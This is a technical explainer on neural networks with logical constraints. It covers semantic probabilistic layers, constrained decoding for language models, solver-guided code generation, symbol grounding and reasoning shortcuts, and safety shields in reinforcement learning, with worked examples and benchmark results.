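Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn this calculation into the last layer of a network:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q_\theta(y \mid x)\; c(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q_\theta(y \mid x)\; c(x,y).$$

Here $q_\theta$ is a learned distribution over outputs, and $c$ is 1 if the output satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. A forbidden output has probability zero whatever the weights are, so the constraint is guaranteed by construction. This requires $Z$ to be positive, so at least one allowed output must have nonzero probability under $q_\theta$. Unlike the independent probabilities in the example, $q_\theta$ can also represent correlations between labels. The guarantee covers only the labels, so it would still hold if the network had learned to label lamp posts as pedestrians.

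*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) uses the same quantity $Z$, the probability that a sampled output satisfies the formula, to define a training penalty called *semantic loss*. The penalty is $-\log Z$, up to a constant factor. In the road example it is $-\log 0.352$, or about 1.04. Training on it lowers the probability of "crossing" and raises the probabilities of the other two labels. This makes violations less likely but, as with any soft constraint, does not rule them out.

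Ahmed and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the correct answer exactly, then the percentage that satisfied the rules. The entropy version of semantic loss also rewards confident predictions.

| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | Semantic loss with entropy | Semantic probabilistic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
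| Shortest path in a small grid | 5.6; 7.0 | 28.5; 75.2 | 30.1; 91.6 | 37.6; 100 |
| Ranking a person's sushi preferences | 1.0; 2.7 | 15.0; 69.8 | 18.2; 96.0 | 20.8; 100 |
| Warcraft paths, 12 × 12 maps | 55.0; 56.9 | 59.4; 61.2 | Not tested | 78.2; 100 |

The layer's rankings always placed each sushi type exactly once, but nearly four in five were wrong. On the Warcraft maps, the plain network labelled more individual squares correctly (97.7%, against 96.3% for the layer), but a single wrong square can break a path. The 96.0% that Vlastelica and colleagues reached on maps of this size is not directly comparable, because they counted any lowest-difficulty path as correct, while Ahmed and colleagues counted only the labelled one.

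### Why counting is harder than solving

With $n$ true-or-false labels there are $2^n$ outputs, so adding them up one by one soon becomes impossible. The sum $Z$ is a *weighted model count*: the total weight of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. *Knowledge compilation* rewrites the formula as a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes this total. For the road rule, with $p_c$, $p_p$ and $p_k$ for the probabilities of crossing, pedestrian and cyclist, one such circuit is

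$$Z = (1 - p_c) + p_c\,\bigl[\,p_p + (1 - p_p)\,p_k\,\bigr] = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.28 = 0.352.$$

The terms of each sum describe mutually exclusive cases, so the sum counts no case twice. The factors of each product concern different labels, so multiplying them is correct. Backpropagation works through the circuit as through any other layer. Ahmed and colleagues also build $q_\theta$ as a circuit that splits the labels in a compatible way, which lets them compute $Z$ in time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. With some circuits they only approximate the most probable output, so the result still satisfies the formula but a more probable one may exist.

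A SAT solver can stop at the first solution it finds, while a counter has to account for all of them. Counting is at least as hard as solving, since a count above zero shows that a solution exists. It can be hard even when solving is trivial. If every clause has the form "$a$ or $b$", with no negations, setting all the variables to true satisfies the formula. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of such formulas is complete for *#P*, the class of problems that consist of counting the solutions of an NP problem.

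Compilation happens once, before training, and every example uses the same circuit. For a difficult formula, the circuit may be too large to build. One shortcut is to stop compiling early and use a partial circuit that covers only some of the allowed outputs. Lucile Dierckx, Alexandre Dubray and Siegfried Nijssen warn in an AIhub article that the gradients of such circuits can point the wrong way. For the road rule, a partial circuit that covers only the case "crossing and pedestrian" would compute $p_c\,p_p$, which increases as $p_c$ increases, while the true $Z$ decreases. Training on the partial circuit would therefore push $p_c$ in the wrong direction.

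Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen add a second circuit built from the forbidden assignments found so far. The two circuits give a lower and an upper bound on $Z$, which together limit the error in the gradient. A layer that used only the lower-bound circuit would never violate a hard constraint, but it would make some valid outputs impossible. A layer that used the upper-bound circuit could violate the constraint.

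### Architectures that avoid the count

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, write the constraint as a list of alternatives and give the network a separate output branch for each. For the rule "$x \ge 2$ or $x \le -2$", the branches compute

$$h_1(r) = g(r) + 2, \qquad h_2(r) = -g(-r) - 2,$$

where $r$ is the raw output and $g$ is a function that is never negative. If $g(r) = \max(0, r)$ and the raw output is 1, the branches give 3 and −2, and both satisfy the rule. The network also learns how probable each branch is. MultiplexNet can handle linear inequalities over real numbers, whereas the formulas in a semantic probabilistic layer contain only true-or-false variables. Its weakness is the length of the list, which can grow exponentially with the number of rules, as in DisjunctiveNet. Ahmed and colleagues put the number of alternatives for their path-finding task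 in the trillions.

Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz designed a layer that needs much less computation and works for class hierarchies, such as one in which every cat is an animal and every animal is a living thing. The layer, described in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), gives each class the highest score found among itself and its subclasses. If the network scores "cat" at 0.8 and "animal" at 0.5, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8, so any threshold that accepts "cat" also accepts "animal".

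Both this layer and the semantic probabilistic layer always respect the hierarchy. Ahmed and colleagues compared the two on 12 datasets from genomics, medical imaging and other fields, and their semantic probabilistic layer got the complete set of labels right significantly more often on 11. On images of microalgae, for example, it scored 58.7%, compared with 48.2% for the hierarchical network. The hierarchical layer is still attractive when the rules are this simple, because it needs no circuit.

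### Masking tokens in a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Constrained decoding* sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text could follow it, and rescales the rest. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a partial text *completable* if some continuation satisfies the constraint, and the method is meant to keep the text completable at every step.

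A program decides which tokens to mask by tracking the text with a finite automaton or a grammar. A finite automaton moves between a fixed number of states as it reads characters, which is enough to require, for example, exactly four letters. A *context-free grammar* can also track nesting, so it can ensure that every opening bracket in JSON has a matching closing one. JSON is a common format for passing data between programs, and language models use it for most calls to outside tools.

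Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. XGrammar, a widely used engine, works out in advance which tokens each grammar state accepts or rejects, so during generation it only has to check the few that depend on earlier text. In tool calling, the available tools can change with every request, so the grammar changes too, and XGrammar took more than a second to prepare a new one. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut this to about 10 milliseconds by reusing the parts that grammars share and preparing other parts only when the text reaches them. In its tool-calling tests, generation was at most 6% slower than with no constraint.

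Individual steps can still be slow. *GRID* (2026) timed several engines on an SQL grammar. One of the fastest, llguidance, took 15 microseconds to compute a typical mask, but 1.2 milliseconds at the 99th percentile.

### How masking distorts the distribution

The semantic probabilistic layer rescales the probabilities of complete outputs, while constrained decoding rescales probabilities one token at a time. The resulting distributions can differ greatly. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Without constraints, only 1% of its answers starting with A would be valid, compared with 90% of those starting with B. Because some valid answers start with each token, constrained decoding allows both, and the model still picks A 90% of the time.

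Without a mask, about 9% of the valid texts the model writes would open with A. Valid texts opening with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those opening with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A's share is 0.009/0.099. Masking raises this share tenfold and then forces the model to write continuations to which it assigns very low probability.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let $h$ be the probability that the model, without a mask, will finish a given partial text validly. The right probability for the next token $v$ is

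$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) \times \frac{h(\text{text so far, then } v)}{h(\text{text so far})}.$$

For A this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, which is again 9%. Computing $h$ means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, the same kind of sum as $Z$. A circuit can compute this sum for a distribution designed to allow it, but no practical method computes it exactly for a large language model. The simplest alternative is to generate complete texts without a mask until one is valid. This samples from the right distribution, but it takes about ten attempts on average in this example, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees a valid text.

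*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates $h$ with a small separate model called SHIM. For each grammar, SHIM trains on 1,000 texts generated without constraints and labelled by whether they are valid. It learns to predict validity from the candidate token and from what the masking engine already records about its position in the grammar. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by its estimate for that token. It never restores a masked token, so the grammatical guarantee still holds.

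Özgü and colleagues measured the remaining distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. SHIM's divergence, averaged over their grammars, was a fifth to a quarter of plain masking's, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. A method that corrects the distribution by repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking, and its divergence was about ten times SHIM's. SHIM may be harder to train for a grammar that the model almost never satisfies unaided, because few of the 1,000 texts would then be valid.

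*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask switched on. It uses reinforcement learning to reward good complete outputs, so that the model adapts to the restriction.

### Effects on the quality of answers

Despite this distortion, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking the final answer cannot reduce the chance of getting it right. The result holds if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Masking divides the probability of each valid text by the share of probability that the allowed tokens had at each step. These shares are at most 1, so dividing by them cannot lower the probability.

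The example with A and B shows how both findings can be true. If the correct answer is the only valid text that starts with B, masking raises its probability slightly, from 0.09 to 0.1. But generating texts until one is valid would raise it to 0.91. Masking is no worse than a single unconstrained attempt, but it can be far worse than repeated attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger gains when the constraint carried information about the answer. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. With the same written reasoning, this constraint raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, from 62.9% to 68.7%. Across the models tested, such constraints improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. Constraining the reasoning itself was less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics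 problems but lowered one model's accuracy on a competition test by 6.6%.

Earlier reports that structured output harms reasoning often changed the prompt and the decoder together. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately in six open-weight models. Merely asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Three newer commercial models scored almost as well when asked for a format as they did with free text. But when its service enforced an XML grammar, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 59 points lower on mathematics than it did with free text.

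*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports a similar drop. Hermes 4 405B, an open model, produced correct JSON on the first attempt 92.5% of the time without constraints and 35.0% with them. If the proof by Nguyen and colleagues is right, masking alone cannot cause such a drop. Either the prompts differed, or the constraint ruled out the form in which the model would have written the correct answer.

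A simple way to reduce errors is to let the model reason before the constraint applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the equation $3(2x - 1) = 81$. A model that had to answer immediately in JSON returned 27, which is the value of $2x - 1$. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then used it to produce the JSON, it returned the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with a billion weights. The average over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The final output is still guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, because the mask applies to all of it.

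### When the token limit cuts an output short

Masking ensures that a text can still be completed, but generation may stop before it is. Services limit the number of tokens, and a JSON object cut off before its last bracket is invalid. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks with a limit 10% above the length of the correct answer. With ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable allowed token each time, three existing engines produced valid JSON only 4% to 36% of the time. The two models tested had wasted much of the limit on spaces and line breaks.

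TruncProof estimates how many more tokens would be needed to finish the JSON object after each candidate next token, and masks any candidate that would exceed the token limit. All of its outputs were valid JSON, but only 21% matched the correct answer for one model and 2% for the other. Searching over many continuations raised these figures to 58% and 41%, but took 11 to 20 times as long.

An object with a missing bracket is easy to detect, as is an undefined value from a solver layer, but a refund request would still look normal if the token limit cut off a digit.

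### Constraints that need a solver during decoding

An automaton can limit a refund to a whole number from 0 to 100, and a grammar can ensure that the request has the right fields. Neither can, in general, ensure that a program declares each variable before using it, or that an invoice total equals the sum of its lines. If the text has a maximum length, an automaton can enforce such a rule, but it may be too large to build. Other rules depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a manager approved the refund, and need a separate check before the action takes effect.

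*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya et al., 2026) uses a solver to enforce safety rules while a model writes C programs. In one example, a function requests memory and then stores `16 / num` in it. The grammar of C allows this, but the request may fail and `num` may be zero, and no later code can repair either mistake. AGDecode treats the unwritten parts of the program as unknowns and translates the whole program into logical conditions. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for a safe way to complete the program, and AGDecode rejects the proposed token if none exists.

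With a 5-second limit, the solver timed out on between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks. Rejections typically took one or two milliseconds, and successful checks one to two seconds. In *conservative* mode, AGDecode rejects a token when the solver times out, which preserves the guarantee but may block good programs. The experiments used *speculative* mode, which accepts the token and relies on a later check to cover the whole program so far. The guarantee then depends on a successful check of the finished program.

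Most timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the solver has to check every expression that could begin with `i`. Checking a complete statement is usually easy, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements and going back if a check fails. Their prototype could not go back. If the model wrote `*` to read from a pointer that might be empty, AGDecode could block the pointer's name but could not remove the `*`, and the program almost always reached a dead end. The prototype also lacks a full model of memory, so a program that passes can still read past the end of an array.

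## Whether the symbols mean what the constraints assume

A rule about pedestrians applies to whatever the network labels "pedestrian". *Symbol grounding* is the link between a network's input and the symbols used in the constraints. Let $g(x)$ be the symbols that correctly describe an input $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the symbols the network produces. A solver layer guarantees that its output and $c(x)$ together satisfy the rule. The people who wrote the rule wanted the output and $g(x)$ to satisfy it, but the solver never receives $g(x)$.

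In the refund example, a payment of 250 needs a manager's approval. Suppose no manager has approved it, but the customer writes, "Your manager said this was fine." If the network sets "approved" to true, the solver finds no conflict and the system pays, which breaks the policy even though the symbols satisfy the rule. A shield over a robot's actions has the same weakness if a learned sensor supplies its symbols.

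When the symbols have labels, a test set shows how often the network misreads them. In end-to-end training, the network has to learn the symbols from the final answers alone. It may fail to learn them, or it may learn wrong meanings that still lead to the right answers.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

SATNet's original test on Sudoku images seemed to show that one system could learn both the digits and the rules from solved puzzles. Chang and colleagues traced the leaked labels in that test to the training loss, which compared all 81 cells of SATNet's output, including the given ones, with the solved board. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of symbols, because SATNet copies the given cells to its output and the loss on them is zero. With images, the copied values are the digit network's guesses, so the loss on those cells trained that network directly on the correct labels.

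When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy on the image puzzles fell to 0%, and the digit network never did better than chance. Even with the leaked labels, 8 of 10 random starting points failed completely, and the average test accuracy was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the system began to solve puzzles only after the digit network had learned.

The sensitivity to starting points was partly a software problem. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, removed it by fixing a bug in the gradient code and taking the predictions for the given cells straight from the digit network. The corrected SATNet solved 66.5% of the puzzles with leaked labels, but still none without them.

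Topan and co-authors then trained SATNet without the leak. InfoGAN, a network that generates images, first sorts the digit images into groups by appearance, and a classifier learns to recognize the groups, which are not yet linked to digits. While SATNet learns the rules, a special loss matches groups to digits by comparing the cells where SATNet predicts each group with the cells where each digit appears in the solution. Once the matching is clear, ordinary training resumes.

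This method solved 64.8% of the puzzles, almost as many as the corrected SATNet with leaked labels. However, it needs the initial groups to be about 88% accurate, and 4 of 10 InfoGAN runs fell below that. It also requires the number of symbols in advance and images that fall into groups matching those symbols. Handwritten digits form such groups, but a symbol such as "approved by a manager" probably has no typical appearance.

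*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) reports better results without a solver. Its transformer, the type of network behind language models, applies the same block repeatedly and revises its estimate for every cell each time. It used 32 repetitions in training and 64 in testing. With labels only for the empty cells, it solved 93.5% of the same puzzles. It also solved 75.6% of a harder set with as few as 17 given digits, on which Topan's version of SATNet solved none. Penalizing violations of Sudoku's rules during training raised the 75.6% to 83.6%.

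This network does not guarantee that the constraints hold, so it can return a board that breaks the rules. But on the harder puzzles, it identified 99.4% of the given digits without being trained on any digit labels. The solved puzzles therefore contained enough information to ground the digits, and SATNet's training had failed to use it.

### Wrong meanings that fit every example

For other tasks, the training data do not contain enough information to identify the correct grounding. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong grounding that still satisfies the constraints and gives correct final answers in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits one at a time and is trained on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. The training data include the images and the totals, but not which digit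 each image shows.

Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six add up to 5. If different kinds of image can be assigned the same digit, 60 assignments fit both sums, and 59 of them are wrong. More handwriting samples of the same two sums would not reduce this number.

Adding different sums can rule out the wrong assignments. Suppose the training data also include 2 + 4 = 6. If the network reads images of 2 as the digit $a$, it must read images of 3, 4 and 5 as $5-a$, $6-a$ and $3+a$. Any $a$ from 0 to 5 works, so 6 assignments remain. With $a = 4$, for example, the network reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 2 and 7, and all three totals are still correct. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read images of 4 as 4, which leaves only the correct assignment.

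The same thing can happen in driving. Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data show only whether it should stop. A network can learn to turn on "red light" for both and never turn on "pedestrian". It makes no mistakes in training, because both symbols lead to the same action.

Now suppose the same network is used in an ambulance, with an added rule that when the alarm is on, the vehicle may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The alarm is a direct signal, so the network does not have to recognize it.

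| Scene | Symbols from the faulty network | Ordinary rule | Alarm on, correct symbols | Alarm on, faulty symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The faulty network causes no errors in any scene under the ordinary rule. When the alarm is on, the ambulance drives at pedestrians even though its solver enforces the new rule correctly.

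A shortcut can also undermine formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is on. This is true of the faulty network but doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians, because "pedestrian" is never on. The system's explanations are wrong too, since it would attribute every stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people only want accurate decisions that comply with the rules on the symbols. This holds as long as the rules and the range of situations stay the same, but in the ambulance example a small change is enough to make the shortcut harmful.

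### When only the correct grounding fits

The number of shortcuts can be calculated. Let $\alpha$ be the function that turns the correct symbols $g$ into the symbols the network produces, and let $\beta$ be the function that applies the rules to get the final answer. The network answers every training example correctly if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in training.}$$

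*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of groundings that fit the data equals the number of functions $\alpha$ that satisfy this condition. The theorem covers groundings that always give the same reading for the same symbols. It assumes that each input has one correct description and that the description determines the answer. The function that leaves every symbol unchanged is the correct grounding, and all the others are shortcuts.

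In the driving example, three of the four scenes require a stop, and the network may map each of them to any of the three. That gives $3^3 = 27$ groundings, 26 of which are shortcuts, even if the training data include every scene. In general, an answer shared by $M$ combinations of symbols multiplies the number of groundings by $M^M$. If the answer is the parity of three bits, each answer has four combinations, so $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ groundings fit.

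A network can also spread its probability over several readings, so there are infinitely many shortcuts of this kind whenever two definite groundings fit the data. According to a theorem in the 2026 introduction, every network that fits the data perfectly has the correct grounding if no definite shortcut exists and if mixing two readings that imply different answers always makes the answer less certain. DeepProbLog, a programming language that computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all readings that imply it, meets the condition on mixing. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible fit, and it does not cover combinations of symbols that never occur in training.

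Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check whether a grounding is unique by using a solver to search for a second assignment of meanings that satisfies the constraints. A simple preliminary test is to swap the meanings of two symbols. If the constraints still hold, the grounding is not unique.

A rule can pass that test and still allow more than one assignment of meanings. Suppose three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each image's number is one more than the previous image's, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one does not. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the assignment is unique is as hard as proving that a SAT formula has no solution, and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.

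As with SAT, typical cases can be much easier than the worst case. On eight benchmarks with up to 21 symbols, the check took about half a second or less, with the search capped at 10,000 shortcuts. Requiring a different meaning for each symbol removed every shortcut in two of the eight, but the driving benchmark BDD-OIA still reached the cap. In a separate test without that requirement, Takemura and colleagues removed BDD-OIA's shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time. They had to fix all 21, so the rules did not reduce the work. But the analysis used only a few synthetic examples for this benchmark, and the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

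### Reading symbols separately and adding tasks

In the formula, the count depends on the rules, the range of training examples, the training loss and the structure of the network, so each is a possible place to intervene. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested remedies of each kind with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (which replace true and false with degrees of truth).

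Restricting the network's structure can be very effective against shortcuts. A network that reads two images of digits together can interpret a 4 differently depending on its neighbour. Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on sums of two digits, using all 100 combinations. Among the networks that learned the task almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None had learned one when the network had to read each image separately. Sums such as 4 + 4 = 8 then determine the digits, as in the earlier example.

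This remedy requires no labels, but it suits inputs that divide neatly into one part per symbol, unlike a street scene. It also fails when the training data leave out too many combinations. In another test, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The test used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. Networks that read each image separately scored between 85 and 99 on the sums, but at most 0.3 on the digits themselves.

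Adding a second task rules out groundings that fit only the first. Six ordered pairs of digits sum to 5, but only 2 and 3, in either order, also have a product of 6. In an experiment with three pairs of images, networks trained on sums alone scored 0 on the digits, and those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78. Networks trained on both scored at least 98.

The ambulance example shows how to choose a useful task. If the training data also include correct decisions with the alarm on, a red light alone has a different pair of answers from any scene with a pedestrian. Only 4 of the 27 groundings remain. They differ in whether the network detects a red light when a pedestrian is also present, but all of them get "pedestrian" right, which is enough for a safety rule about pedestrians. However, somebody must design such a task and collect answers for it.

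### Labels, reconstruction and balance

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. If the labels cover every symbol in every combination that occurs, only the correct grounding fits. A few labels may be enough when the rules already exclude most other groundings. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, four kinds of image stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling the first image as 0 leaves two, and labelling the second as 1 leaves one.

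Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network learns to rebuild the input from the symbols and a separate description of style, such as handwriting. This penalizes groundings that merge different scenes, because the symbols then lack the information to tell them apart, but it doesn't prevent groundings that swap symbols. In the driving example, reconstruction would reduce the 27 groundings to 6, the correct one and five shortcuts, one of which swaps pedestrians and red lights completely. Complex images are also hard to rebuild.

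Another penalty, which Marconato and colleagues call an entropy loss, encourages the network to use all the values of each symbol equally often. It discourages the network from reading everything as the same digit, but it is misleading when some values are rare.

On the test with even and odd pairs, none of these remedies worked reliably alone. Symbol labels left the digit score near 0 with DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and raised it to 21.5 with semantic loss. Combining labels with the entropy loss gave scores of 88.0 with DeepProbLog, 98.6 with Logic Tensor Networks and 41.5 with semantic loss. Adding reconstruction raised DeepProbLog's score to 96.2 but made little difference to the others.

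The results on real driving images, from the BDD-OIA dataset, were weaker. The dataset has 21 symbols, such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and the system must decide whether the car may go forward, stop, or turn left or right. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it was the only one of the three methods that guaranteed compliance with the rules.

| Training of DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA | F1 for actions | F1 for symbols |
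|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy loss | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With symbol labels and entropy loss | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Symbol labels raised the score on symbols by 21 points and lowered the score on actions by 3. A developer who looked only at the actions would choose a system with worse symbols. Even with labels, the symbol score was around 60, which is much too low for a safety rule to rely on. In many images, annotators had also wrongly marked the symbols needed for a left turn as absent. All four systems satisfied the rules on their symbols, so checking compliance did not reveal these differences, and finding them required test images with labelled symbols.

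### Showing uncertainty instead of guessing

If the data cannot determine a symbol's meaning, it is still possible to estimate the uncertainty, for example by training several networks and comparing their symbols. In the driving example, the networks might all output "stop" while some detect a pedestrian and others a red light. The system could then request labels for those two symbols, or avoid applying a new rule that depends on the difference. This doesn't correct the grounding, and it fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut. It also multiplies the computation needed for training.

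Many systems cannot represent this uncertainty because they give each symbol its own independent probability. Suppose the evidence shows that a scene contains either a pedestrian or a red light, but not which. The network should give each possibility a probability of ½. But if the two symbols have independent probabilities of ½, the probability of neither is ¼, so the car would go with probability ¼. The car is certain to stop only if the network assigns a probability of 1 to at least one symbol, which may be the wrong one. Takemura and colleagues cite work by Emile van Krieken and others that demonstrates this problem. Layers that represent correlations between symbols, such as the semantic probabilistic layer, can avoid it.

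### Differentiable logic programming

A logic program is a list of if-then rules. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, write such a program as a matrix with one row per rule, and give each statement its own output in the network. If a rule has $n$ conditions with truth values $w_1, \dots, w_n$ between 0 and 1, the truth value of all of them together is

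$$\max\bigl(0,\; w_1 + \dots + w_n - (n-1)\bigr).$$

Two conditions with values 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.7. Changing either value changes the result by the same amount, so a violated rule sends a training signal to each of its conditions, unless the result is 0.

Takemura and Inoue tested the method on images of the digits 0 to 4, starting with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of labeling the digits satisfy all four sums, but only one is correct. Of the other two, one reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method read correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP is an older system that calls a logic solver during training.

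| Sums in training | Differentiable logic programming | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| With 0 + 2 = 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 0.2 |
| With 0 + 2 = 2, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of these test images, and both shortcuts misclassify all the others, so an average accuracy of 41.1% suggests that nearly every run learned a shortcut. Adding the fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, rules out every assignment except the correct one, but differentiable logic programming still reached only 68.3%. A unique grounding therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The last two sums add no logical information, but they evidently made training easier.

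Takemura and Inoue also attribute DeepProbLog's results to shortcuts, but shortcuts cannot fully explain them. Any network that satisfied even the original four sums would read the zeros and ones correctly and score about 41%. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, so either it had not learned to satisfy the sums or something was wrong with the test.

They also examined rules that a network can satisfy without learning anything. The training data contained no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9. The network trained with semantic loss did this and recognized none of the sixes. Differentiable logic programming recognized 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognized 97.7%. When the roles of 6 and 9 were reversed, the figures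 were 65.6% and 96.2%.

Differentiable logic programming recognized only 42.4% of the sixes and 19.4% of the nines in a second collection of handwritten digits. Takemura and Inoue tested only digit images and leave real scenes, such as those in BDD-OIA, to future work.

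## Constraints on sequences of actions

To enforce a rule over time, a system must avoid every state from which a violation is inevitable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car has not yet broken the rule "never hit the wall", but every sequence of actions now ends in a crash. A checker that tested only the immediate result of each action would approve every action until the one that causes the crash.

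### Safety, liveness and the winning region

Engineers write rules about sequences in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A *safety property*, such as "never hit the wall", is a rule whose violations each happen at a definite point in the sequence and cannot be undone by anything that follows. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, such as reaching the destination. No finite run can violate it, because the car might still arrive later. A car that stays parked never hits the wall but also never arrives, so a system that enforces only safety may make no progress.

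Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. In an example from *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Checking this requires the current state and a memory of when the submarine picked up the diver. A finite automaton with 31 states provides that memory.

The states from which a system can maintain a safety property form a *controlled invariant set*. Every state in such a set has at least one action that keeps the system inside it, as *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) explains. For the car, the set contains every combination of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/10$.

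### Solving a game in advance

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for such agents. The method has four steps.

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, and a program converts it into an automaton that detects violations.
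2. The engineer supplies an abstract world model containing only the details that matter for the rule.
3. A program combines the two and solves a game in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses how the environment responds. The states from which the first player can always avoid a violation are the *winning region*.
4. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the winning region.

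In a simplified version of the car, the distance to the wall is a whole number of cells and the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves. At speed 3 it must move at least 2 cells, so the program removes the states with speed 3 and distance 0 or 1, and likewise the state with speed 2 and distance 0. In the next round it removes speed 3 with distance 2, because even braking leads to speed 2 with distance 0, which was already removed. A third round removes nothing, so the remaining states are the winning region.

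At speed 3 and distance 4, keeping that speed would leave the car one cell from the wall. A one-step check would allow this, but the shield blocks it and permits only braking. If the outcome also depends on the environment, such as whether another car pulls out, a state remains in the winning region only if some action keeps the car in that region whatever the environment does.

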